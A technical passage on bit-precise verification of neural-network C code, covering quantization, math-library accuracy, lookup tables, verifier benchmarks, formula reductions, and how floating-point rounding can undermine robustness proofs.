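Extra precision did not consistently make the networks safer. Six of the 52 verdicts differ between 8 and 32 bits. With the added precision, two Iris properties change from unsafe to safe, and four Vocalic properties change from safe to unsafe. Sena and colleagues suggest that the affected boxes are about as large as the network can tolerate, so a tiny difference in the arithmetic changes the verdict. A coarse format can also hide a counterexample that lies between two representable inputs.

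"Safe" verdicts are especially doubtful for the shortest formats. All 27 Iris properties were safe at 6 bits, but that format has no fractional bits. Because the inputs were scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they could only take the values 0 and 1. A box around a typical flower may therefore contain few or no representable inputs, in which case a "safe" verdict means little.

Sena and colleagues conclude that safety is mostly stable across formats, which supports aggressive quantization as long as engineers verify the result. Their data support this better for long word lengths than for short ones. For Iris, verdicts stopped changing at about 12 bits, except for the setosa property that changed at 32. For Vocalic, they stopped changing at about 14 bits. The popular 8-bit format is in the range where verdicts still changed. The paper is also inconsistent about this format. It describes the 8-bit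 Vocalic counterexamples as ⟨4, 4⟩, which cannot hold values of 8 or more, but the neurons can reach 53.9.

The counterexamples changed with precision. At 8 bits, the altered vowels differed visibly from the originals because few grey levels were available. At 32 bits, the changes were faint noise across the whole image, which a person might not notice.

Verification times varied by six orders of magnitude, but word length explained little of this. Times tended to rise with word length up to about 15 bits and then levelled off. For some properties, such as the smallest box around the vowel A, the time was almost the same at every length, while for others it went up and down with no clear trend. Sena and colleagues think the size of the input region and the number of active neurons are probably better predictors. They set no time limit, and attribute the timeouts to excessive memory use on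 a machine with 128 GB.

These 2021 results come from running ESBMC 6.6 on two networks with fewer than 50 neurons each. NeuroCodeBench 2.0 does not update them, because it tests floating-point code. Later research on quantized networks includes more specialised methods. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) cites QVIP, which uses integer linear programming, and QEBVerif, which verifies bounds on quantization error. Such a bound would help with the 2.7 example. If quantization can change the output by at most 0.06, a proof that the real-valued network's output stays above 2.76 also shows that the fixed-point output stays above 2.7.

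## Activation functions and the C mathematics library

SoftSign needs only an absolute value, an addition and a division, and the solver's floating-point theory defines all three. Most other smooth activation functions also need an exponential or something similar, which that theory does not include. C programs get these functions from the standard mathematics library, `math.h`:

| Function | Formula | Library calls |
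|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) | `expf` |
| Hyperbolic tangent | (e²ˣ − 1)/(e²ˣ + 1) | `tanhf` |
| GELU | ½x·(1 + erf(x/√2)) | `erff` |
| SoftPlus | log(1 + eˣ) | `expf`, `logf` |
| Softmax | e^(xᵢ) divided by the sum of all e^(xⱼ) | `expf` |

In the GELU formula, erf is the error function from statistics. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

A ReLU becomes a single if-then-else term, and Song and colleagues write that no other nonlinear activation function has such an efficient encoding. The header only declares `expf`, as `float expf(float x);`. The function's body is in a library linked after compilation, so a verifier that reads the C file has no code for calls to `expf`.

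### What the standards promise

IEEE 754 requires correct rounding for its mandatory operations, which means the machine must return the exact result rounded once. Manino and colleagues list these operations as addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square root, fused multiply-add, negation and absolute value. Exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions are in a separate clause, titled "Recommended operations" in the ISO/IEC (2020) edition. A programming language may leave them out, but if it offers them as conforming operations, they must also round correctly.

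The C99 standard leaves the accuracy of the `math.h` functions to the implementation, meaning the compiler and its library. *J.3.6 Floating point* lists this accuracy among the choices that an implementation must document. GCC, one of the most widely used C compilers, documents it with the sentence "The accuracy is unknown." C99 also leaves the accuracy of `+` and `*` to the implementation, but an optional annex ties the basic operations and the square root to IEEE 754, so in practice accuracy is mostly in doubt for the other `math.h` functions.

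Correct rounding is difficult for these functions because the exact value of eˣ can lie very close to the midpoint between two representable numbers. The library must then compute many extra digits to determine which way to round. Many libraries instead allow a small error, measured in ulps (units in the last place, the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers).

Single precision has 4,278,190,080 finite values, according to *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single Precision* (Zimmermann, 2020). That is few enough to measure this error completely for a one-argument function, by running it on every value and comparing the results with those of MPFR, a library that guarantees correct rounding. Double precision has far too many values for this, so *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Extended Double and Quadruple Precision* reports only the largest errors that a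 search found, and the true maximum may be higher.

An error in the last digit can decide whether a property holds. For example, the sigmoid should be monotonic, and it can be coded as `1/(1 + expf(-x))`. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, and x occurs only once in this formula, so if `expf` rounds correctly, a larger input never gives a smaller output. (This argument does not apply to SoftSign, where x occurs in both the numerator and the denominator.) But if a library's `expf` is slightly too high at one input and slightly too low at the next, it can decrease where it should increase, and the sigmoid can then fail to be monotonic too. The same C file could therefore satisfy a monotonicity assertion on one device and violate it on another.

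The benchmark's labels have the same weakness, because Manino and colleagues assume that every `math.h` function rounds correctly. They warn that some labels may be wrong if any of them does not.

C23, the newest version of C, moves only part of the way towards IEEE 754. Its draft reserved names such as `cr_exp` and `cr_tanh` for correctly rounded functions. The C committee's floating-point group, CFP, found that the list lacked `cr_erf`, `cr_sqrt` and others, and proposed reserving every name that begins with `cr_`. In the message *correctly rounded mathematical functions*, Zimmermann (2022) offered to supply such functions to the developers of Newlib, a C library for embedded systems, for use alongside the faster existing ones. They would work in every rounding mode, so a program could compute eˣ rounded down and then rounded up to get lower and upper bounds on the exact value.

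However, reserving a name does not require compilers to provide the function, and the C standard still does not fix the accuracy of plain `expf`. On this point, a newer GCC manual says the same for C23 as for C99. Nothing has changed for existing network code that calls `expf` or `tanhf`.

### Refusing the program

A verifier can handle a call to a C mathematics library function by rejecting the program, letting the function return any value, substituting a lookup table, or analysing the source code of a real implementation.

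The verifier 2LS searches the program for function names on a list that includes `exp`, `log`, `tanh` and `erf`, and stops with the verdict "unknown" if it finds one. CPAchecker reports an unsupported feature when it reaches a call such as `tanhf(x)`. Refusing to analyse these programs cannot mislead the engineer, but it leaves many networks unchecked. In the experiments by Manino and colleagues, 2LS returned "unknown" on 894 of 912 tasks. Only 180 of the 912 tasks call such mathematical functions, so 2LS also returned "unknown" on more than 700 programs that do not.

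### Returning an arbitrary value

CBMC treats most of these calls like a nondeterministic input. Suppose the harness assumes that x lies between 0 and 10, and the program continues:

```c
float e = expf(-x);             /* CBMC: may be any float */
float y = 1.0f / (1.0f + e);    /* sigmoid */
assert(y >= 0.5f);
```

The assertion is true, because e⁻ˣ is at most 1 when x is not negative. But if the verifier can assign any value to `e`, it can set `e` to 4, which makes y equal to 0.2, and report a violation. The counterexample is spurious, since no real `expf` returns 4 for a negative argument.

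The proof would succeed if the model limited `e` to values from 0 to 1 for arguments of zero or less, because the denominator would then be at most 2. CBMC restricts some functions in this way, for example `cosf` to values between −1 and 1. But a fixed range does not help with properties that compare two calls. To check that the sigmoid is monotone, the harness calls `expf` twice, and the verifier can assign the two results independently, so the larger input may get the smaller output.

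This method can raise false alarms, but a "safe" verdict holds whichever library the device uses, because the arbitrary values include the one that the real library returns. Manino and colleagues inspected CBMC's counterexamples and traced a large majority of its wrong verdicts to underspecified mathematical functions. They could not do the same for the verifier Pinaka, which also raised many false alarms, because it gave no counterexamples.

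UAutomizer, another software verifier, also approximates functions such as `tanhf`, but when the approximation prevents it from completing a proof, it can return "unknown" and name the function responsible. Even so, 12 of its "unsafe" verdicts on the benchmark were wrong.

### Replacing the function with a table

Sena and colleagues compute the activation function in advance at evenly spaced points and store the results in an array. The program then looks up a value instead of calling `expf`. For the sigmoid, the code could look like this:

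```c
#define N 1001
static const float table[N] = { /* sigmoid(-20), sigmoid(-19.96), ... */ };

float sigmoid_table(float u) {          /* u must not be NaN */
    if (u <= -20.0f) return table[0];
    if (u >=  20.0f) return table[N-1];
    int i = (int)((u + 20.0f) * 25.0f); /* 25 samples per unit */
    return table[i];
}
```

The number of samples follows from how steep the function is. A function g is Lipschitz continuous with constant λ if its values never differ by more than λ times the distance between the inputs:

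|g(u) − g(v)| ≤ λ·|u − v|

Suppose the table covers an interval of length L with N samples, including both ends. The samples divide the interval into N − 1 gaps, each of length L/(N − 1). The program replaces u with a sample v at the edge of its gap, so u and v are at most one gap apart, and the error is at most λL/(N − 1). To keep it within a chosen tolerance ε, we need

λL/(N − 1) ≤ ε, or N ≥ 1 + Lλ/ε.

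The sigmoid is steepest at 0, where its slope is 0.25, so λ = 0.25. Between −20 and 20, L = 40. For a tolerance of ε = 0.01, the table needs

N ≥ 1 + 40 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 1,001 samples.

The samples are then 0.04 apart. Beyond ±20 the sigmoid is within about 0.000000002 of 0 or 1, so one value on each side is enough. Rounding u to the nearest sample, rather than down as above, would put it at most half a gap away, so 501 samples would suffice.

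The theorem also covers functions with jumps, as long as they consist of finitely many Lipschitz pieces. A step function has two constant pieces with λ = 0, so each needs only one sample. The number of samples depends heavily on the function. QNNVerifier includes tables for the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent that are accurate to 0.002, and users can add others. On the interval above, that accuracy would require 5,001 samples for the sigmoid. The exponential itself would need far more because its slope keeps growing. Between −20 and 5 the slope reaches 148, and a tolerance of 0.01 would require about 371,000 samples.

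This makes softmax a poor candidate for a table. If softmax is only the last layer of a classifier, the engineer can leave it out because it keeps the scores in the same order. Sena and colleagues do this and compare the scores directly. The engineer can't leave softmax out when it is in the middle of a network or when the property concerns the probabilities.

### How the resolution of the table changes the verdict

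Sena and colleagues compared three tables on the Iris and Vocalic networks, with fixed-point formats of 8, 16 and 32 bits. The tables covered inputs from −6 to 6, rounded to one, two or three decimal places, which corresponds to 121, 1,201 and 12,001 samples. Outside that interval, they returned the function's limits, such as 0 and 1 for the sigmoid. The verdicts were:

| Network and verdict | One decimal place | Two | Three |
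|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, safe | 72 | 72 | 70 |
| Iris, unsafe | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Iris, timeout | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Vocalic, safe | 21 | 22 | 20 |
| Vocalic, unsafe | 54 | 53 | 0 |
| Vocalic, timeout | 0 | 0 | 55 |

Increasing the table's precision from one decimal place to two changed only one verdict, for a Vocalic property that went from unsafe to safe. The one-place table may have created the original counterexample. With three places, the verifier found no counterexamples. It timed out on all 62 properties that it had refuted with two places, and on four that it had proved.

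The finest table was also less accurate than one would expect from its 12,001 samples. By the theorem, its error for the sigmoid is at most 0.00025 between −6 and 6. Just beyond 6, however, the table returns 1 while the sigmoid is about 0.9975, an error of about 0.0025. The middle table has the same worst error, so the extra samples did not reduce it, and doing so would have required a wider interval.

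The team settled on two decimal places. They ran every counterexample from that table through a MATLAB version of the network with the original functions, and all were genuine. This check rules out false alarms but does not test the "safe" verdicts.

A table can make a "safe" verdict wrong. For example, an assertion might state that the sigmoid's output is at most 0.505 for inputs from 0 to 0.039. With the 1,001-sample table above, the program rounds all these inputs down to 0 and returns 0.5, so the verifier correctly proves the assertion for the program with the table. But the real sigmoid violates the assertion, reaching about 0.5097 at 0.039. The table's error stays within its tolerance of 0.01 throughout, but this assertion requires a smaller error.

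Later layers can enlarge the error. If an output neuron adds ten sigmoid values with weights of 2, an error of 0.0025 in each can shift the sum by 0.05. A proof applies to the original function only if the property holds with a margin larger than the total error. Alternatively, the lookup can be allowed to return any value within ε of the table entry. This range always includes the true value, so a "safe" verdict applies to the original function (apart from rounding), but some spurious counterexamples reappear.

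Sena and colleagues recommend making ε much smaller than the step between neighbouring fixed-point numbers, but their own ε is not that small for the longer formats. At 16 bits, the Iris network has at most 10 fractional bits, which gives steps of about 0.001, but the theorem guarantees an accuracy of only 0.01 for the hyperbolic tangent with two decimal places.

None of this is a problem if the device itself uses the same table, as small processors often do.

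### Verifying the library's own code

An engineer can also give the verifier a real implementation of `expf`. A typical one writes x as k·log 2 + r, where k is an integer and r is small. It approximates eʳ with a polynomial and multiplies the result by 2ᵏ, which only requires changing the exponent bits. All these steps are ordinary C, so the verifier can translate them like the rest of the program. This makes the formula longer, adding several multiplications for every neuron.

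Manino and colleagues tried this with two libraries. MUSL uses established algorithms from an older library, FDLIBM. Its documentation guarantees correct rounding for the square root and small errors for the other functions. CORE-MATH rounds correctly, and its algorithms have formal proofs. However, it has no single-precision square root. Its sine and cosine need 128-bit arithmetic, which most verifiers do not support, so the team left those two functions out.

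The choice of library determines which devices a proof covers. A proof that uses MUSL's code applies to devices that use the same version of MUSL. Correct rounding allows only one result for each input, so a proof that uses CORE-MATH's code applies to devices with any library that rounds correctly.

The team extracted the 32-bit functions, replaced CORE-MATH's special bit-manipulation operations with plain C, and appended one library or the other to each task. They ran the 2024 versions of eight verifiers, again with 15 minutes per task. The 180 tasks that call the library include all 58 on mathematical functions and about three quarters of those on activation functions. The rest are layers such as softmax, and Hopfield networks with hyperbolic tangents. Over all 912 tasks, the results for six of the tools were:

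| Tool | Wrong: no library | Wrong: MUSL | Wrong: CORE-MATH | Correct: no library | Correct: MUSL | Correct: CORE-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 121 | 25 | 69 | 371 | 354 | 375 |
| Pinaka | 82 | 5 | 24 | 115 | 123 | 112 |
| ESBMC | 0 | 3 | 0 | 162 | 147 | 131 |
| CPAchecker | 0 | 17 | 0 | 37 | 46 | 39 |
| PeSCo | 10 | 45 | 10 | 49 | 46 | 48 |
| UAutomizer | 12 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 |

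CBMC and Pinaka benefited most. With real code for `expf`, CBMC no longer treated the function's result as arbitrary, and the spurious counterexamples largely disappeared. Nearly all of the 25 wrong verdicts that remained with MUSL probably come from one group of ReLU networks. These networks call no mathematical functions, so MUSL could not have corrected the 24 wrong verdicts CBMC gave on them without a library. CORE-MATH removed fewer errors, perhaps partly because CBMC still had no code for the square root, sine and cosine.

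The number of correct verdicts hardly changed for these two tools. On the 180 library tasks, CBMC gave 169 definite answers without a library and only 57 with MUSL. Manino and colleagues attribute the drop to the additional code the tool has to analyse. Some of the correct answers it lost may have been right by chance, because a verifier that lets `expf` return any value will report a violation in most programs, and that report is correct whenever the program is unsafe.

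ESBMC became slightly worse. It already uses parts of MUSL internally for some functions, so a second copy could improve it less. The three wrong verdicts were all false alarms. When the team ran the programs on the reported inputs, the outputs satisfied the assertions. The team does not explain what caused the false alarms.

Without a library, CPAchecker and PeSCo, which builds on it, rejected nearly all of the 180 tasks. With MUSL, CPAchecker gave 27 definite answers and PeSCo gave 37, but most of these were wrong. CPAchecker still reported most mathematical functions as unsupported, even when the file contained code for them. Both tools answered fewer of these tasks with CORE-MATH than with MUSL. Manino and colleagues think this is because CORE-MATH often calculates in double precision and then rounds the result to lower precision. Double precision makes the multiplication circuits almost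 five times as large.

With either library in the file, UAutomizer returned "unknown" on every task, including ReLU networks that never call the added functions, so its zeros are also not an improvement. DIVINE did the same with both libraries, and 2LS did with MUSL.

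## Making the formula smaller before solving it

Library code, floating-point circuits and lookup tables all enlarge the formula. A bounded model checker tries to shrink it or narrow the search before calling the solver.

The formula has the form C ∧ ¬P, where C describes the program and P the property. If the tool replaces part of C with an equivalent expression, the verdict stays the same. If it deletes part of C, it allows more runs, which may cause a false alarm but cannot hide a violation. If it adds a constraint, it excludes runs, and a wrong constraint can make the tool report an unsafe program as safe.

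### Constants, simplification and slicing

The three-neuron program from the section on symbolic execution has two Boolean inputs, x and y. It computes a = 2x − 3y, b = x + 4y and f = 3x + y, applies a ReLU to each, and asserts that a ≤ 2, b ≤ 5 and f ≤ 4.

Constant propagation replaces variables with their known values. If the harness sets x to 1, the first sum becomes 2 − 3y. If it also sets y to 1, the sum is −1 and the ReLU becomes ite(−1 < 0, 0, −1).

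Expression simplification then applies algebraic rules such as these:

```
ite(true, p, q) = p
ite(c, p, p)    = p
c ∧ true        = c
```

The condition −1 < 0 is true, so the ReLU reduces to 0. These rules hold in any arithmetic, but others depend on the number type. With integers, the tool can delete any product that has a zero weight. In floating point, zero times infinity is NaN, so the tool must first establish that the input is finite. The zero-weight rule matters for the NeuroCodeBench networks that encode logical formulas, because a weight is zero whenever a variable is missing from a clause.

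Slicing removes the assignments that no assertion depends on. If the program asserts only f ≤ 4, the neurons a and b disappear:

```
x1 = nondet0
y1 = nondet1
f1 = 3*x1 + y1
f2 = ite(f1 < 0, 0, f1)
assert f2 <= 4
```

Slicing saves little in a fully connected network, because every output depends on nearly every hidden neuron. It is more useful for removing unused library code. When Manino and colleagues appended a mathematics library to 732 tasks that never call it, most verifiers performed about as well as before, and the researchers attribute this to slicing.

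Slicing only deletes constraints, so it cannot remove a violation. It can change the verdict in one case, when a contradictory `assume` concerns a variable that no assertion uses. The original program is then vacuously safe, but the sliced program may be unsafe.

### Removing ReLUs whose sign is known

Interval analysis applies the bound propagation from the first section to the variables of a program. With x and y between 0 and 1, the three sums have these ranges:

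| Sum | Range | Can it be negative? | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2x − 3y | −3 to 2 | yes | 0 to 2 |
| b = x + 4y | 0 to 5 | no | 0 to 5 |
| f = 3x + y | 0 to 4 | no | 0 to 4 |

The conditions b < 0 and f < 0 are always false, so the tool can delete both ReLUs. Here the intervals also prove all three assertions, so the solver isn't needed. In larger networks the bounds are usually too loose to prove the assertions, but they can still show that some ReLU conditions are always true or always false.

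Incremental solving achieves the same simplification by calling the solver during symbolic execution. The tool adds the condition a < 0 to the formula so far, checks whether the result is satisfiable, and then removes the condition. It does the same for b < 0 and f < 0, and deletes a ReLU whenever its condition is unsatisfiable. The solver keeps lemmas (facts it has deduced) while they remain valid, so a later check may need less work. This method is as reliable as the solver itself, but it requires extra solver calls.

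Sena and colleagues also used Frama-C, a separate open-source analyser for C code, to compute intervals for the intermediate variables. They added these intervals to the program as `assume` statements so that the solver would not search outside them.

### Which reductions saved time

Sena and colleagues measured each technique's effect by switching the techniques on or off one at a time. They used 52 robustness properties of the small Iris and Vocalic networks, each in 8-, 16- and 32-bit fixed-point versions, for 156 tasks in total. As in their other experiments, the only limit was the machine's 128 GB of memory.

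| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Expression simplification off | no task finished before memory ran out |
| Frama-C intervals added | safe cases up to two orders of magnitude faster, no gain on unsafe cases |
| ESBMC's own intervals added | almost none |
| Slicing off | slightly slower, most visibly on short runs |
| Constant propagation off | none |
| Incremental solving on | no improvement |

The first result shows a very large effect, but it is hard to attribute to a single rule. According to the paper, turning off simplification also disables much of constant propagation, and simplification includes the reordering of sums discussed below.

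Constant propagation had no constant inputs to propagate, because a robustness property lets every input vary. It should help more when a harness fixes some inputs, as in the Hopfield task, which sets 33 of 64 inputs to 1.

Safe and unsafe cases probably differ because the solver can refute a property with one counterexample, which it may find quickly even in a large search space. Proving the property requires excluding every input, so a smaller space saves work.

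Sena and colleagues suspect that the many solver calls in incremental solving take more time than reusing lemmas saves. They think it could still save time when an engineer checks many properties of the same network, but they did not test this.

The choice of solver mattered as much as any reduction. Yices was considerably faster than the others on most tasks, sometimes by two orders of magnitude. Bitwuzla and Boolector took almost the same time as each other, and Z3 failed to finish most runs. The formulas combined bit-vectors with arrays, a category in which Yices had done well in a 2020 solver competition.

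### What newer tools may have changed

These results are for 2021 software, and both the solvers and ESBMC have changed since. The clearest change is to ESBMC's own intervals, which then covered only integer variables. *ESBMC v7.4* (Menezes, Aldughaim and colleagues, 2023) describes a new analysis that deletes conditions whose outcome is certain and replaces a variable with a constant if its interval contains only one value.

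*Interval Analysis in Industrial-Scale BMC Software Verifiers* measured the effect on 9,537 competition programs. ESBMC proved 2,789 programs safe with intervals and 2,611 without them, while the number of violations it found fell slightly, from 1,657 to 1,654. This matches the 2021 pattern. The largest gain was on Intel firmware of about 190,000 lines, where ESBMC timed out after three days without intervals but reached a verdict in eight hours with them.

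Neural networks probably do not benefit as much. The programs came from the 2023 competition, which did not yet include NeuroCodeBench, and the published analysis deals with Booleans and integers. Menezes and colleagues switched off interval arithmetic for the 2024 competition because it slowed the tool down on long loops. Without it, the analysis gives every sum an unlimited range and cannot tell whether a neuron's input is negative.

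ESBMC's overall progress on neural network code has been uneven. When Manino and colleagues ran its competition versions on their 912 tasks, the 2024 version solved 162 correctly, the 2025 version 231, and the 2026 version 114. These totals do not isolate the effect of any reduction, but they are a good reason to repeat the 2021 measurements before relying on them.

Evidence on newer solvers is also indirect. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) reports that negative numbers slowed Bitwuzla down significantly on quantized networks. The remedy was to group positive and negative weights separately and replace multiplications with shifts and additions. In this style, 2x₁ − 3x₂ becomes

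```
(x1 << 1) - ((x2 << 1) + x2)
```

where `<< 1` doubles a number. The encoding uses bit-vectors wide enough to prevent overflow, so the regrouping is exact. A solver's ranking can therefore depend on how the tool writes the sum.

### When a tool may reorder a sum

A loop adds a neuron's products one after another. With eight products p₁ to p₈, the last addition depends on the six before it. Rebalancing groups them in pairs instead:

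((p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄)) + ((p₅ + p₆) + (p₇ + p₈))

Summing eight terms takes seven additions either in sequence or as a balanced tree, but the tree shortens the longest chain of additions from seven to three. Sena and colleagues describe the rebalanced formula as smaller and rebalancing as crucial, though their experiment did not test rebalancing separately from the other simplifications. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, also credit reordered sums with making bit-vector verification feasible for small but interesting networks.

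Rebalancing relies on addition being associative, which is true of integers that wrap around. With four bits, which hold −8 to 7, the sum (7 + 1) − 1 first wraps to −8 and then back to 7, the same result as 7 + (1 − 1). But only the first order overflows, so a tool that checks for overflow must still examine the sums in their original order. If the device saturates, replacing values that are too large with the maximum, the first order gives 6 instead of 7.

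Rebalancing a floating-point sum can hide a bug. In the section on converters, a neuron's output was exactly 1 if the program added the bias first, and slightly more if it added the bias last. If the C code adds the bias first, the assertion that the output exceeds 1 is false, but a tool that regrouped the sum could still prove the assertion.

Sena and colleagues compared a sequential loop with balanced code and found very similar running times. The verdicts agreed on 155 of the 156 tasks, and the exception was a timeout. The researchers conclude that the order of operations does not affect their method's performance or verdicts. However, all these networks used fixed-point arithmetic, and the published command line includes the option that makes ESBMC treat floats as fixed-point numbers. The finding therefore does not extend to IEEE floating-point code, where a tool has to preserve the source's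 order of operations.

### What a wrong interval can hide

An inserted interval is a constraint that the verifier does not check. Suppose an engineer takes the range of 2x₁ − 3x₂ from the first section, −0.1 to 0.4, and adds it to the single-precision code:

```c
float u = 2.0f*x[0] - 3.0f*x[1];
__VERIFIER_assume(u >= -0.1f && u <= 0.4f);
```

The range is correct for real-number inputs with x₁ between 0.7 and 0.8 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.5. But the constant `0.7f` is slightly less than 0.7, so at the corner (0.7f, 0.5f) the program computes about −0.10000002, which is below `-0.1f` (about −0.100000001). The assumption therefore discards a permitted input, and the verifier would miss any violation there. An interval analysis has to use the program's arithmetic or widen its bounds enough to cover the rounding.

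The order of the preparation steps can cause larger errors. In the workflow that Song and colleagues describe for QNNVerifier, Frama-C computes the intervals before the tool replaces the arithmetic with fixed-point operations and the activation functions with tables. The intervals therefore apply to a different program from the one ESBMC checks.

Intervals computed on the original program can hide a violation in the fixed-point version. In the single-input example from the section on fixed-point arithmetic, truncation lowers the output from 2.745 to 2.6875, below the required 2.7. An interval analysis of the original program would put the output very close to 2.745. Assuming that interval in the fixed-point version would exclude its only run, so the verifier would report "safe" despite the violation. Sena and colleagues avoid this in their worked example by replacing the arithmetic and the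 activation functions before they run Frama-C.

*Interval Analysis in Industrial-Scale BMC Software Verifiers* reports that ESBMC's built-in analysis may produce incorrect intervals for programs with function pointers, which C code can use to select an activation function. The version of the analysis that performed best also treats integers as unbounded, so it does not model wraparound in fixed-point sums. A version that does model wraparound solved fewer tasks because it took longer to run.

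An engineer can guard against wrong intervals by asserting each one before assuming it:

```c
assert(u >= lo && u <= hi);
__VERIFIER_assume(u >= lo && u <= hi);
```

If the interval is wrong, the verifier now reports a violation instead of silently dropping runs. It must also prove one more condition for every neuron, which may offset some of the time saved.

### Borrowing bounds from dedicated verifiers

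As the first section showed, plain intervals can be too loose because they treat every neuron as independent. Suppose a second layer of the three-neuron program computes v = 3b − f. Since b lies between 0 and 5 and f between 0 and 4, interval analysis puts v between −4 and 15 and has to keep its ReLU. But b is x + 4y and f is 3x + y, so

v = 3(x + 4y) − (3x + y) = 11y,

which is never negative. Many dedicated verifiers keep such linear expressions in terms of the inputs, and can therefore remove this ReLU.

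If the sign of a ReLU's input is uncertain, these tools enclose the ReLU between straight lines. For the neuron a, whose sum u ranges from −3 to 2, suitable bounds are

0 ≤ ReLU(u) ≤ 2(u + 3)/5.

The upper line meets the ReLU at both ends of the range. The bounds remain linear, so the tool can carry them through the next layer without splitting the problem into cases.

Henzinger and colleagues tested how much range information helps a bit-precise encoding. They built bit-vector formulas directly from quantized networks, without going through C. These networks limit each neuron's output to values between zero and a maximum. If the maximum is 15 and the analysis shows that a neuron stays between 3 and 10, neither limit applies and the formula can omit both. Four bits are also enough to represent this value. An 8-bit multiplication needs only about a sixteenth as many clauses as a 32-bit one.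 Together with the removal of redundant bit-level logic, these steps made verification up to three orders of magnitude faster than with existing tools on two robustness benchmarks.

Software verifiers have adopted less of this. ESBMC 7.4 includes contractors, which use the condition of an `if` or a loop to narrow the ranges of its variables. In the case split from the first section, the branch with 2x₁ − 3x₂ < 0 forces x₂ above 0.466, and a contractor can derive this kind of bound. Menezes and colleagues say that the results can be too broad and need more rigorous evaluation.

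It is also unclear how much the solver would gain from tighter bounds. *Interval Analysis in Industrial-Scale BMC Software Verifiers* reports that more precise intervals changed the solving time by less than 1% on ordinary software. Tighter bounds could help more with neural networks, because the solver can skip the case split for every ReLU that the bounds show is always active or always inactive. But the multiplications, which make up most of the formula, would remain.

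Manino and colleagues plan to adapt linear bounds and branch and bound to floating-point code. The bounds will need a margin for rounding, because an expression that equals 11y in real arithmetic may have a slightly different value when the program computes it from rounded values of b and f.

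## Does a proof about real numbers cover the deployed program?

The case for checking neural networks as code, and not only as functions on real numbers, has three premises:

1. What runs is a finite-precision program.
2. A proof about the real-valued network can fail for that program.
3. Bit-precise checking of the C source covers the program that runs.

The conclusion is that engineers should check safety-critical networks as code.

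Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* makes an exception only for experimental analog hardware. If anything, the gap between real numbers and machine numbers is widening, because specialised accelerators tend to use 16-bit or even 8-bit formats, as Manino and colleagues note. The other two premises need more support.

### Proofs that failed in practice

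Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tried to find counterexamples to robustness proofs from MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the network into a mixed-integer optimisation problem. They trained two small image classifiers, one on handwritten digits (MNIST) and one on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For each classifier, they took 32 images that MIPVerify had proved robust and darkened them until MIPVerify could only just prove them robust. A small permitted change to such an image can make two classes score almost the same, so a rounding error can determine the predicted class.

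They then searched around these variations using five implementations of convolution available in PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases they found an image that MIPVerify had ruled out:

| Implementation | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, cuDNN's implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
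| GPU, cuDNN's Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The weights were the same in every row, so the differences come from the code. The Winograd algorithm is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, and half of the proofs failed with it.

Since the researchers had adjusted every image so that MIPVerify could only just verify it, the table shows that such proofs can fail but not how often they fail on ordinary images. CROWN, a less exact verifier that computes linear bounds, verified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones, so its looser bounds acted as a safety margin. That margin was not enough when Jia and Rinard also chose the network's weights.

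Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether loose bounds protect verifiers in general. The certifier tested uses an upper bound on how fast a network's outputs can change, so it underestimates robustness. It has a formal proof of correctness and computes in exact fractions, so its own calculations introduce no rounding. Murray still found false certificates for three normally trained image classifiers, but only for perturbations between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. For the perturbation sizes researchers normally use, such as 0.3 for MNIST, Murray searched around every certified test image and found no false certificates.

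The result changed when Murray altered the weights to make rounding errors large. The search then refuted 24 certificates on MNIST, 204 on Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 370 on CIFAR-10, which were between 0.25% and 7.9% of those issued. The altered MNIST network was still 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier does not check for rounding errors, so it could not distinguish the altered networks from the originals.

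The second premise is therefore true, but how much it matters in practice depends on where the network comes from. Rounding is unlikely to break the proof if the engineer trained the network and the property holds by a wide margin, but the engineer cannot assume this if someone else supplied the weights.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier also rounds because it computes in floating point, so Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact, real-valued output despite this rounding. It is practically sound if its bounds contain the output that the deployed system produces, even when that output varies from run to run.

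Interval arithmetic achieves theoretical soundness by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász and colleagues proved that this does not guarantee practical soundness. The first section showed that adding 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in double precision gives different results in different orders. Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, lists the interval bounds for the same sums:

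| Order | Floating-point result | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

The exact sum is 2⁵³ + 2, and both intervals contain it. But if the verifier adds the small numbers first and the device starts with the large one, the verifier reports 2⁵³ + 2 as the only possible result, while the device returns 2⁵³.

Szász and colleagues proved that if the verifier and the deployed program add numbers in the same order, the verifier's interval always contains both the floating-point result and the exact one. If the order is unknown, the verifier has to cover every possibility, and even ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways. Sorting the numbers does not solve the problem, because for any fixed rounding mode there are sums where adding from largest to smallest does not give the lowest possible result. Szász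 and colleagues therefore argue that practical soundness takes significantly more computation.

They also tested several well-known verification methods on networks designed to behave differently depending on the number format or the order of operations. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Like Murray's experiment with altered weights, this result concerns networks from a malicious supplier. It does not show how often an honestly trained network would mislead a verifier.

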